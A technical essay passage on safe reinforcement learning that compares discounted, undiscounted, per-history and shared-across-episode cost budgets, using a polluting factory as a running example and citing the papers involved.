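The best defense of discounting is that γ can describe a real chance that the process ends. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, set out the equivalence. Suppose the factory closes after each day's release with probability 1−γ, whatever has happened before. The chance that it is still open on day t is γ^t. If the closing time is independent of what the controller does, the expected total of all releases before closing is

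Σ_t P(still open on day t) E[c_t] = Σ_t γ^t E[c_t]

which is the discounted sum. Late releases count for less because they may never happen.

The formula printed by Paternain and colleagues has an extra factor of 1−γ because it uses the probability of closing on day t instead of the probability of still being open. The factor doesn't affect which policy ranks best, but at γ = 0.99 it would change the size of a budget a hundredfold.

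On this reading, the factory has a 25% chance of reaching day 138. If it does, it runs for another 100 days on average and releases 100 units, so the expected total under the 138-day schedule is 25 units, as the budget requires. *λ-Reachability* (2026) similarly treats γ as the probability that an episode continues when it discounts a value function for safety.

The equivalence holds only for expected totals. Even if the factory closes at random, there is a 9.1% chance that it is still open on day 238, when that day's release takes the stock over the threshold. Under the steady schedule, the chance of passing 100 is 1.8%. Requiring the discounted budget to hold almost surely doesn't help, because γ^t is an average over closing times and gives little information about a run that lasts long.

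The defense also works only if γ matches the actual risk of closure. At γ = 0.99, the factory would last 100 days on average. If the owner expects it to last 20 years (about 7,300 days), γ should be about 0.99986, and a release a year from now keeps 95% of its weight. Designers usually choose γ for other reasons. Georgiev and colleagues complain that it is arbitrary and has little meaning in engineering. They accept that discounting might suit very unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but consider it dangerous in robotics.

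Closure must also be independent of the controller's behavior. If regulators close factories that pollute, a careful factory will probably stay open longer than a careless one, and a single γ cannot describe both. Closure also leaves the solvent in the ground. This doesn't matter if the constraint counts releases, since a closed factory releases nothing. But if the constraint counts the level of solvent in the ground, the random-ending interpretation omits whatever remains after closure.

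### Errors over a fixed horizon

Many tasks end after a known number of steps. A discounted budget can then guarantee a limit on the total, but the budget may have to be tiny. The factory can release 100 units in T days at the lowest discounted cost by releasing them in the last 100 days. That cost, (γ^{T−100} − γ^T)/(1−γ), is the largest budget that keeps permanent solvent at or below 100 units. It is 23.2 for 200 days but only 0.0075 for 1,000 days, and the factory could release no more than that many units on the first day, when the ground is clean.

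Benchmarks often combine an undiscounted limit with discounted training. In the tasks used by *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a simulated robot runs for up to 1,000 steps and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. The expected total cost must not exceed 25. The evaluation uses undiscounted totals, but the algorithms train their value functions on discounted ones.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* warns that the limit must be on the same scale as the sum it constrains. Here, a limit of 25 speeding steps in 1,000 is a rate of 0.025, so the equivalent discounted limit at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5. A designer who keeps the limit at 25 permits ten times the intended rate.

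Even with the budget converted to 2.5, a robot could obey the speed limit for 367 steps, speed for the remaining 633 and stay within budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns a benchmark budget of 25 into a per-step threshold of 25(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 0.25 per step, or 250 over 1,000 steps, so a policy can meet the threshold and still exceed the original limit. The paper therefore checks its trained policies against that limit separately.

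Similar errors arise when the designer limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the permitted probability is p. Capping the expected number of unsafe steps at p also keeps this probability at or below p, but the discounted number up to step T can understate the undiscounted number by a factor of up to 1/γ^T. Capping the expected discounted number at pγ^T therefore keeps the probability of a violation up to step T at or below p.

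Paternain and colleagues prove this guarantee, which covers only the steps up to T. With p = 1%, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the cap is 0.00000043. Their theorem also assumes that some policy is safe enough to satisfy the cap. At these settings, that policy's chance of ever entering an unsafe state must be at most about four in a billion.

In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the error that results without so strict a cap. They consider steps 0 to T and allow an average of p/(T+1) unsafe steps per step, weighted by γ^t. If γ = 1, the probability of a violation is then at most p. If γ is lower, the bound rises to p + ε, where

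ε ≤ pT(1−γ)/(2γ^T)

For a fixed horizon, the error shrinks in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1, and Mestres and colleagues describe it as being of order pT(1−γ). To remove it entirely, they replace p/(T+1) with the stricter value

pγ^T(1−γ)/(1−γ^{T+1})

Multiplied by the sum of the weights, this is pγ^T, the same cap as in the 2019 theorem. For p = 1% and γ = 0.99, their exact formula for ε gives these values:

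| Number of steps | Bound on the probability of a violation | Uncorrected cap on discounted unsafe steps | Corrected cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05% | 0.0096 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 1.71% | 0.0063 | 0.0037 |
| 500 | 29.9% | 0.0020 | 0.000066 |
| 1,000 | above 100%, so no guarantee | 0.0010 | 0.00000044 |

The description "of order pT(1−γ)" is accurate only while T is small compared with 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here. For larger T, the γ^T in the denominator dominates. The larger values in the table are not merely the result of a loose proof. A policy that is always safe for the first 499 of 500 steps, but unsafe on the last step in 29.9% of runs, satisfies the uncorrected constraint. With 1,000 steps, a policy can be unsafe for the last 20 steps of every run and still satisfy it.

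Horizons of this length are common in robotics. Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in episodes of 500 decisions and a drone in episodes of 1,000. They chose γ below 1 because it worked better in practice, and they report that the robots were much safer than the guarantees implied. A designer who also needs the guarantee can use the corrected cap or raise γ. At γ = 0.9998, the uncorrected constraint limits the probability of a violation over 1,000 steps to 1.11%.

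## Timing incentives and repeated checks

A discounted budget of 25 lets the factory release no solvent for 138 days and then release a full unit every day forever. Whether a profit-maximizing controller would choose that schedule depends on how its designer discounts profit. Even if the controller gains nothing by delaying releases, it can still gain from actions whose harm arrives late. Checking the constraint again during operation can block some of these schedules, depending on which limit applies at each check.

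### When waiting pays

Let γ_r be the discount factor for the reward and γ_c the one for the cost. A unit of solvent released on day t adds γ_r^t to the discounted profit and uses γ_c^t of the discounted budget. One unit of budget spent on day t therefore buys

γ_r^t / γ_c^t = (γ_r/γ_c)^t

units of discounted profit. The best schedule releases the daily maximum on the days with the highest ratio, until the budget is gone.

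With equal factors the ratio is 1 on every day. In the factory, discounted profit and discounted cost are then the same sum, so every schedule that uses the whole budget of 25 earns exactly 25. The controller has no reason to wait, but no reason to avoid waiting either. If γ_r is above γ_c, the ratio grows and late days are the best ones. If γ_r is below γ_c, early days are. With γ_c = 0.99, three schedules that fit the budget earn these discounted profits:

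| Schedule | γ_r = 0.98 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a day from day 0 until the budget runs out | 22.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| 0.25 units a day forever | 12.5 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| nothing for 138 days, then 1 unit a day forever | 3.1 | 25.0 | 100.1 |

At γ_r = 0.98, the controller releases 28.6 units and stops, so the groundwater stays well below the damage threshold of 100. But the reward produces this result, not the constraint. If someone retrains the controller with γ_r = 0.995, the same constraint allows it to choose the last schedule, which never stops polluting.

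If the profit per unit of solvent grows by a fraction g each day, the ratio becomes ((1+g)γ_r/γ_c)^t. So even when γ_r and γ_c are equal, any lasting rise in the price of the factory's product favors delay, and any lasting fall favors early use.

Most CMDPs use one discount factor for both sums, but there are good reasons to use two. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, point out that discounting can represent interest on money, costs that fall as producers learn, or the chance that a machine fails, and that the rates of these processes are unrelated. Suppose the factory's owner derives γ_r from an interest rate of 5% a year, which gives 0.99987 a day, while the engineer leaves γ_c at 0.99 because the learning algorithm works well at that value. A unit of budget then allows 37 times as much profit after a year as on the first day.

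Unequal discount factors also change what a good policy looks like. Feinberg and Shwartz show that such problems reduce to ordinary discounted ones if the state includes the number of the current step. In the factory example, a controller that observes only the stock can't distinguish day 0 from day 137 while the ground is clean, so it can't wait exactly 138 days. It can still delay at random by starting full release with a probability of 0.33% on each clean day. If it never stops afterwards, its expected discounted cost is 25 and it waits 300 days on average. At γ_r = 0.995 this earns 80, which is less than the 100.1 earned by a controller that tracks the date but more than the steady schedule earns.

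*Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy when there is one objective and one constraint with different discount factors. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) shows that the number of constraints limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs in any run. For instance, if the factory could release only 0 or 1 unit a day, the early schedule would need a single random choice. The factory would release one unit a day for the first 28 days, release one more on the next day with a probability of 63%, and then stop.

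### A fixed total and Hotelling's rule

If the budget is an undiscounted total, γ_c is 1, so the ratio is γ_r^t, which falls from the first day. A controller with γ_r = 0.99 and a total budget of 100 units therefore releases 1 unit a day for 100 days and then stops.

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets how much reward a unit of cost offsets, gives the same result as a price. A release on day t adds γ_r^t times that day's profit to the objective and subtracts λ for the budget it uses. It is worthwhile if the profit per unit, in the money of day t, exceeds

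λ/γ_r^t

This price of using the budget rises by a factor of 1/γ_r each day, or about 1% when γ_r = 0.99. In the factory, it starts at about 0.37 and on day 100 passes 1, which is the profit on a unit of solvent.

Economists know this as Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling's 1931 work on exhaustible resources. If a permit can be saved, its owner can sell it now and earn interest on the money, or keep it and sell later. Both choices are equally good only if the permit's price rises at the rate of interest. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer (2013), in *Managing the climate rent*, apply the rule to a cap on all carbon emissions over a planning period. Their planner maximizes the discounted value of fossil fuel use, and the price of the carbon budget at time t is

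μ(t) = μ(T)e^{−r(T−t)}

where r is the discount rate and T the end of the period. The model treats carbon in the air as permanent. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer defend this with estimates that imply a fade rate of only 0.04% to 0.18% a year, small enough to ignore over a century.

A rising price usually makes a business cut its use gradually rather than stop on one day, because the first units it uses each day tend to be worth more than the last. Suppose the factory's marginal profit from releasing solvent falls linearly each day, from 1 per unit at zero release to 0 at one unit. With γ_r = 0.99 and a total budget of 100, the price starts at 0.16. The factory releases 0.84 units on day 0, less on each later day, and nothing after day 183.

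A more impatient owner uses the budget sooner. At γ_r = 0.98, the same factory releases 0.95 units at the start and makes its last release on day 146, still for a total of 100. Kalkuhl and Edenhofer find the same effect when fossil fuel companies discount the future more than society does, for example because they fear a change in climate policy. Permits that companies can save or borrow between periods then lead to faster extraction. Permits valid for only one period prevent this, but the regulator has to work out the best emissions path in advance.

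When the budget is discounted, the price of a release on day t is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t, which stays constant if the two discount factors are equal. The price of a unit of budget still rises, following Hotelling's rule, but a later release uses less of the budget, and with equal factors the two effects cancel. If γ_r is above γ_c, the price of a release falls over time, halving every 138 days at γ_r = 0.995 and γ_c = 0.99.

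### Harm that arrives after the action

So far, harm has followed immediately from the release. If it arrives k days later, a release on day t still earns γ_r^t but uses only γ_c^{t+k} of the budget. The return per unit of budget is then

(γ_r/γ_c)^t × γ_c^{−k}

Equal factors make the first term 1, but the second still favors actions whose harm is delayed. At γ_c = 0.99, a harm of 100 units that arrives after 300 days counts as 100 × 0.99^300 = 4.9, while an immediate harm of 10 units counts as 10. A constraint with a budget of 5 would therefore permit the first action and forbid the second, although the first does ten times as much harm. The larger harm counts for more than the smaller one only if its delay is shorter than 230 days.

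Suppose the factory can bury its solvent in drums that each leak 300 days after burial, and that burying earns the same profit per unit as pouring it on the ground. Under a discounted budget of 25, a controller that pours can release only 0.25 units a day forever. A controller that buries a full unit every day has a discounted cost of 4.9, less than a fifth of the budget, and earns four times the profit. The stock in the ground reaches 100 on day 400. By then another 300 units lie in drums that haven't leaked yet, so stopping on that day no longer prevents the damage.

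An undiscounted budget counts both methods equally if the sum never ends. If the sum ends after T steps, harm that arrives later counts as zero at any discount factor. For example, if the budget is 100 units over a 365-day year and drums leak 300 days after burial, only the drums buried in the first 65 days leak before the year ends. A controller that buries one unit every day stays within the budget with a recorded total of 65, although 365 units will reach the groundwater. A learning algorithm that compares recorded costs will favor burial even without a model of how they are recorded. Recording the cost on the day of burial would avoid both this error and the one caused by discounting, if the designer knows that the drums will leak.

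### Plans that change on the way

A designer might hope to catch late harm by checking the constraint again as the run goes on. But repeated planning can go wrong even when each plan is sound. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent chooses between play, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. It adds the two discounted sums:

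| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| play forever | 1.00 |
| work forever | 3.00 |
| play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and reaches the same conclusion, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan on the list. The robot in Georgiev and colleagues' planning problem also never reached its goal, but it planned to stay put, whereas Pitis's agent always plans to start work the next day.

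Pitis proves that the problem is general. If objectives have different discount factors, a combined preference that depends only on the present state and action cannot satisfy a set of plausible axioms, including consistency over time. Pitis proposes adding one number per objective to the state so that the agent can track how much weight each objective still has. For the factory, a suitable number would be the penalty for a release, which changes from day to day if the discount factors differ.

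In the factory example, the result can depend heavily on the reward. Suppose the controller makes a new plan every morning, each with a full budget of 25, and carries out only the first day of it. At γ_r = 0.995, every plan begins with a long wait, so the factory never releases anything. At γ_r = 0.98, every plan releases a unit a day for about four weeks and then stops. The controller never reaches the point where a plan stops, so the factory releases a unit every day and the stock reaches 100 after 100 days, even though each plan on its own meets the constraint.

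### Haviv's example and the updated limit

Constrained problems can be time inconsistent even with a single discount factor or no discounting. A plan is time consistent if it remains optimal for the problem the agent faces at each later step. In an ordinary decision process, optimal plans are time consistent because of Bellman's principle of optimality. Moshe Haviv showed in 1996 that this principle can fail under a constraint, using an example that *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyzes in detail.

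Under the average constraint, the expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 0.125. The process first moves, with probability 0.5, to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to a state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a leads to a region that pays $10 a step and has few bad states. Action b leads to a region that pays $20 a step, where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states.

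From the start, choosing action b gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit of 0.125, so the optimal plan chooses a. If the same problem began at y, the agent would choose b, because the share would be only 0.1 and the reward is twice as high. The plan that is optimal from the start is therefore not optimal for the same problem begun at y.

Chong and colleagues reply that the problem at y is no longer the same one. The region that the agent avoided would have used part of the allowance, so the limit that applies at y is

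(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05

Action a meets this limit and b does not. More generally, an optimal plan provably stays optimal at every state it can reach, provided the constraint changes in this way.

The update restores consistency, but it makes today's limit depend on events that can no longer happen. It can also make the limit far too loose, as Chong and colleagues show with a second example. A person buys a lottery ticket and wants to limit the expected chance of going broke to 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give it concrete numbers. The chance of winning is 0.1. A winner who squanders the money is certain to go broke, while a loser who saves goes broke with probability 0.2. If losers save and winners squander, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, which meets the limit. The updated limit for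 a winner is

(0.3 − 0.9 × 0.2)/0.1 = 1.2

which no probability can exceed. Chow and Pavone report that saving in both cases is optimal, with a satisfaction of 12. By their own figures, however, squandering after a win is also feasible and gives 14.

An example is the factory's coin toss, which leaves either nothing or 200 units in the ground and still meets an expected total budget of 100. After tails, the updated limit is 100/0.5 = 200, which allows the damaging 200-unit run.

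Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold almost surely. This rules out the squandering policy that would otherwise be optimal. But in his original example it leaves no feasible policy, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to what the agent's decisions can influence. If the limit covers only the two regions that the agent can choose between, b is the best choice both at the start and at y.

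### Checking the remaining budget after every history

Another way to update the limit is to subtract only the costs from the present run. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) do this in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* for agents that can't observe the state directly. In their example, a rover has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, and rocks cause wheel damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected damage must not exceed 5. Before choosing, the rover takes a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time.

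The expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the reading suggests rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The average of 5 satisfies the ordinary constraint, so the optimal plan enters tunnel A in both cases. Half of the time, the rover enters even though the reading puts the expected damage above the limit and a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction. The formulation causes it, so a better algorithm for the same problem wouldn't prevent it.

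They require instead that, after every history the agent may encounter, the cost so far plus the expected discounted cost to come stays within the original limit. So the expected discounted cost from step t onward must be at most the remaining budget z_t. The update rule for z_t is the usual one for a discounted budget, except that c_t is now the expected cost of the step given what the agent knows. After a warning, z_t is still 5 and the rover has to take tunnel B. After a favorable reading it may enter tunnel A, although one such entry in five still meets rocks. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these constraints, some optimal policy makes no random choices. In the factory, the rule also excludes the coin toss, because the remaining budget after tails is about 100 and the controller plans to release 200.

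But unspent budget grows here too. On day 138 of a clean run, z_t has reached 100, exactly the discounted cost of full release forever, so full release from then on passes the check.

The simplest version of the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the same update to filter actions. At each step, the agent may take only actions from which some policy can keep the expected discounted cost within the remaining budget. This helps when an action can lead to unavoidable later costs, as when a ship enters a crowded channel that it can't leave. The factory can always stop at no cost, so the filter reduces to c_t ≤ z_t. The filter never restricts a factory that has waited, because the factory's account is far above the daily maximum of 1.

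### The same limit after every history

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a check that doesn't carry an account forward. A subprocess-constrained Markov decision process treats every point of a run as a new start. For each history h that the policy can produce, ending at step t in state s_t, the expected discounted cost of what follows must satisfy

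V(h) = E[c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + … | h] ≤ θ(s_t)

where θ is a limit that the designer sets for each state. Low costs in the past earn no extra allowance, and low costs in runs that didn't happen can't excuse high costs in this one.

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25 in every state, the three kinds of check treat the factory's schedules as follows:

| Schedule | Check at the start only | Remaining budget after every history | Limit of 25 after every history |
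|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units a day forever | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| nothing for 138 days, then 1 unit a day forever | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| coin toss on day 0: 0.5 units a day forever, or nothing | allowed | blocked | blocked |

Whenever endless full release begins, its discounted cost from that day is 100, so the new constraint never permits it. The constraint blocks the late schedule as early as day 1, when the discounted cost of the rest of the schedule is 24.98/0.99 = 25.2.

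The steady schedule passes because its discounted future cost is always 0.25/0.01 = 25. If the solvent is permanent, the stock reaches 100 after 400 days and keeps rising. Each new check counts only future costs, not the solvent already in the ground.

What the constraint does provide is a limit on the rate of release. Write V_t for the cost from day t onward, so that c_t = V_t − γV_{t+1}. Adding this up over the first T days gives

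c_0 + … + c_{T−1} = V_0 − γV_T + (1−γ)(V_1 + … + V_{T−1}) ≤ d + (1−γ)d(T−1)

where d is the common limit. For the factory, the right side is 25 + 0.25(T−1). The long-run average can't exceed 0.25 units a day, and permanent solvent can't pass 100 within the first 301 days. The ordinary discounted budget allows that after 238 days.

For harm that fades, a cap on the rate can be enough. The same calculation with the weights of a fading stock shows that, from a clean start,

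H_t ≤ d[γ + (1−γ)/δ]

At δ = 0.005 and d = 25, the stock stays below 75 forever, whereas under the ordinary budget it can pass 100 after 277 days. The highest limit that keeps the stock at or below 100 is d = 33.4. As with a per-step limit, the designer has to know the fade rate, and if that rate is zero, no limit above zero works. If the policy involves chance, the bound applies to the expected stock, not to every run.

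Repeated checks also make the best policy harder to find. In an ordinary CMDP, a stationary policy, which applies the same rule each time the agent is in a given state, can be optimal. Gan and Mandal use a three-state example to show that this can fail under repeated checks. The process starts in s_1 or s_2 with equal probability and moves to s_3, where the agent chooses between two actions before the process ends. One action has no reward or cost, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in s_1 and 1 in the other two states.

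A stationary policy must act the same way in s_3 regardless of the previous state. Any chance of taking the costly action there would break the limit in s_1, so the policy must always choose the harmless action and earns nothing. A policy that remembers the first state can take the costly action only after s_2, which meets every limit and earns γ/2 on average.

Even finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even if the policy may fall slightly short of the best reward and slightly exceed the limits. Gan and Mandal prove this by encoding a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each variable becomes a state that many clauses share. A stationary policy must make the same choice in that state for all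 of them, so finding a good policy amounts to solving the puzzle. Reward and cost are equal at every step of the construction, as they are in the factory.

The problem becomes tractable if the policy may use the history, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time and nobody could list an action for each. Gan and Mandal avoid such a list by computing, for each state, the set of all pairs of expected reward and cost that some permitted policy can achieve from there. They start with a set large enough to contain all these pairs. In each round, they remove any pair whose cost exceeds the state's limit, and any pair that the agent can't produce by taking an action and then continuing with pairs still in the next states' sets. They stop when no more pairs can be removed.

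The agent's first target is the pair with the highest reward in the set for its starting state. It chooses an action, possibly at random, and a new target pair for each state that may come next. Then it moves and repeats this with the target for the state it reached. It only has to remember its current target. In the three-state example, the target in s_3 is a reward and cost of 0 after s_1, and a reward and cost of 1 after s_2.

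The algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid so that it finishes in a limited number of iterations. For a fixed discount factor, its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the requested precision, and the policy comes within the chosen tolerances of the best reward and of each limit. But with γ = 0.99 and tolerances of 1 unit, the grid has about 1.6 billion points for each state, and it grows exponentially with the number of separate costs. The published program searches only for the corners of each set. Gan and Mandal show results for a problem with 4 states and 5 actions, on which the program finished after 37 iterations. The method also needs a complete model of the environment.

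The limit θ can vary by state, which offers a way to protect against permanent harm. If the state includes the stock of solvent, H_t, the designer can set θ to the room left below the damage threshold, 100 − H_t. With more than 100 units in the ground, meeting the limit would require a negative future cost, which is impossible, so no permitted policy ever lets the stock get that high. The steady schedule of 0.25 units a day fails this check as soon as the stock exceeds 75. Releasing one unit a day for 100 days and then stopping passes the check every day.

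## Undiscounted budgets for total harm

A discounted budget allows so much late harm because the weight of each release shrinks with time. A total budget gives every release the same weight:

Σ_t c_t ≤ D

With an undiscounted budget, waiting does not increase how much harm is allowed later. If the total budget D is 100 units, a factory that releases nothing for 138 days can still release only 100 units afterwards.

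### Why the total bounds the stock

Fading can only lower the stock, so each step raises it by at most that step's cost. Adding up the steps bounds the level:

H_{t+1} = (1−δ)H_t + c_t ≤ H_t + c_t

H_t ≤ H_0 + c_0 + … + c_{t−1} ≤ H_0 + D

Setting D = H* − H_0 therefore keeps the stock at or below the damage threshold at every step, whatever the fade rate, the lifetime or the timing of the releases. The designer only has to know the starting level. If the ground already holds 40 units of solvent, the budget is 60. For permanent harm, the budget is also no stricter than necessary, because every run that keeps the stock at or below the threshold satisfies it.

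The second line assumes that no cost is negative. If the factory could pump solvent out, it could release 150 units and later remove 50. The final total would be 100, but the stock would have reached 150 first. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) describes "anytime" constraints, which apply the budget to the running total at every step and so restore the bound when costs can be negative.

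### Costs that nobody can avoid

Suppose a tank leaks 0.05 units a day whatever the controller does. The leak alone uses up a budget of 100 units in 2,000 days, about five and a half years, and no policy can satisfy the constraint for longer than that. A factory that seals its tank after 1,000 days can comply, but only if the controller limits its own releases to 50 units. If an impatient controller uses the whole budget early, the leak will exceed it even if production stops.

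If the solvent is permanent, the constraint correctly rules out every policy, because the leak will raise the stock in the ground past 100 units. But if 0.5% of the solvent fades each day, the leak alone never raises the stock above 0.05/0.005 = 10 units. The budget still rules out every policy, even though the leak does not endanger the groundwater.

The designer could leave the leak out of the cost, in line with Chong and colleagues' view that a constraint should cover only what the agent's decisions can influence. This makes the budget feasible again, but the bound then covers only the controller's share of the stock. To limit the whole stock, the designer has to subtract the leak's share from the threshold, and if the leak is permanent, none of the threshold is left.

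Mathematical work on undiscounted totals usually assumes that costs can stop. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, include a final state that costs nothing and is never left. They allow policies that take infinitely long on average to reach it, but assume such policies are not optimal. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* assumes every step has a positive cost and adds up costs only until the process enters a set of final states. These models do not fit a factory that keeps leaking after it closes.

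### Harm that fades

At δ = 0.005, the groundwater can absorb 0.5 units a day forever, as the analysis of per-step limits showed. A factory that releases this amount uses up a total budget of 100 units in 200 days. Only 63 units are then left in the ground, and less than half a unit is left 1,000 days later, but the factory still may not release anything. Over ten years it earns 100 units of profit, compared with 1,825 for a factory that keeps releasing 0.5 units a day.

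A larger budget helps only a little. If the factory releases its maximum of 1 unit a day, it uses up a budget of 138 in 138 days and the stock reaches 99.9. A budget of 139 would let the stock pass 100. The designer can raise D to 138, but only by relying on an estimate of δ, and the factory must still stop once it has used the budget.

A budget that refills over time seems a better match. Several papers study refilling budgets in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and the state never changes. In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (2022), each round adds a random amount to each resource while the chosen option uses some up. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) releases the budget at a constant rate, so the total cost after t rounds must never exceed t times that rate.

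For the factory, the natural refill rate would be 0.5 units a day. But unused allowance accumulates, so after 139 days without any release, the factory could release 1 unit a day for another 139 days, and the stock would pass 100. The ground regains δH_t units of room a day, which is zero when it is clean, so a refill that matches fading harm has to depend on how much harm is present. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) assumes a known action that always restores at least a fixed amount, and no such action exists for the groundwater.

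### Budgets that restart

Most benchmarks, and much of the theory, apply a budget to a single episode and reset it for the next one. A limit of 25 units per episode allows 25,000 units over 1,000 episodes, which is 250 times the factory's damage threshold. If the solvent stays in the ground permanently, the first four episodes can be enough to reach that threshold.

Restarting the budget with each episode does no damage in a simulation, because the environment restarts too. In Safety Gym, for example, the software rearranges all the objects at the start of every episode. According to *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), if the risk of an irreversible failure is at most ε per step, resetting the agent every T steps caps the probability of failure between resets at 1 − (1−ε)^T. An agent that is never reset has no such cap. But this argument holds only if the reset restores the environment. When a factory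 controller begins a new episode every January, the solvent from the previous year is still there.

The totals can be large even in training. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps in episodes of 1,000, with a limit of 25 expected unsafe steps per episode. A robot that met the limit exactly throughout training would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues tracked cost over the whole of training as an average per step, so that they could compare runs of different lengths. They concede that a much longer run could "average away" early failures. If harm accumulates permanently, the designer needs the total, which is the average multiplied by the number of steps.

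Restarting the budget can be reasonable if harm fades fast enough. At δ = 0.005, a budget of 25 units that restarts every 100 days keeps the stock below 89 forever, even if the factory spends one period's whole budget at the end of that period and the next budget as soon as it restarts. If harm never fades (δ = 0), no restarting budget above zero is safe forever.

### One budget for all episodes

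Limiting permanent harm requires a budget that all episodes share. Researchers call this a knapsack constraint, after a bag with a fixed capacity. The idea comes from *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013), in which an algorithm has a hard budget for each resource over all rounds. One option, the null arm, earns nothing and uses nothing. The algorithm stops as soon as it exceeds a budget, so its last action can overshoot. If a release can be as large as 1 unit, a designer who adopts this rule should set the budget at 99 to keep the total within 100.

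*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extends the idea to a single unbroken run of a decision process, which ends when any resource runs out. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, extend it to K episodes with a shared budget B. Their algorithm estimates the environment from past episodes and plans each new episode so that its estimated expected cost is at most

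(1−ε)B/K

where ε is a safety margin. For a budget of 100 and 1,000 episodes, each episode may use slightly less than 0.1 units. The margin is necessary because the algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore them. The agent can also skip an episode at no cost, so a plan within the limit always exists.

Brantley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm stays within the shared budget throughout training, provided the budget exceeds a bound on the total learning error. That bound grows roughly with the square root of K. A company can buy more fuel for a longer training program, but the groundwater's capacity doesn't increase. With B fixed at 100, the guarantee eventually no longer holds as K grows. The paper's experiments test expected limits per episode, so they provide no evidence about how well the shared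 budget works in practice.

Not all knapsack constraints share one budget across episodes. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), the agent has a hard budget for each episode, and the episode ends when the agent exceeds it. The next episode begins with a full budget.

### A budget met only on average

Many total budgets limit the expected cost, so some runs can exceed them by a wide margin. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but each of those 10 episodes uses four times the budget.

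Suppose these costs are units of solvent that stay permanently in the same ground across episodes. One bad episode brings the ground to the threshold, and a second takes it over. If bad episodes occur independently, there is a 26% chance of at least two in the first ten, even though ten episodes at the mean cost would not exceed the threshold.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes other criteria for an undiscounted total, and these give different assessments of the same policy. The probability of exceeding the budget is 10%. The expected excess, which counts only the amount above 25, is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5. The policy fails a requirement that no run exceed the budget. An agent can reliably meet that requirement only if it keeps track of how much of the budget it has already used.

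Optimal policies can have this uneven pattern because the constraint allows it. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove, under mild conditions, that a problem with one constraint has an optimal solution that mixes at most two deterministic policies. An agent can carry out the mixture by picking one of the two at random at the start. The factory's coin toss between releasing nothing and releasing 200 units is one such mixture.

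Even constraints that theorists call "hard" may hold only in expectation. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require the expected cost of every episode to stay within the limit, with high probability, throughout learning. The agent starts with a policy known to be safe and mixes in other policies to explore. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy has an expected cost of at most 15 and a new policy may cost up to 65. If the agent runs the safe policy with probability 0.8, the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 65 = 25. The constraint holds in every episode, although one episode in five may cost 65.

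An expected budget does give some protection to individual runs. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(total cost ≥ H*) ≤ E[total cost]/H*

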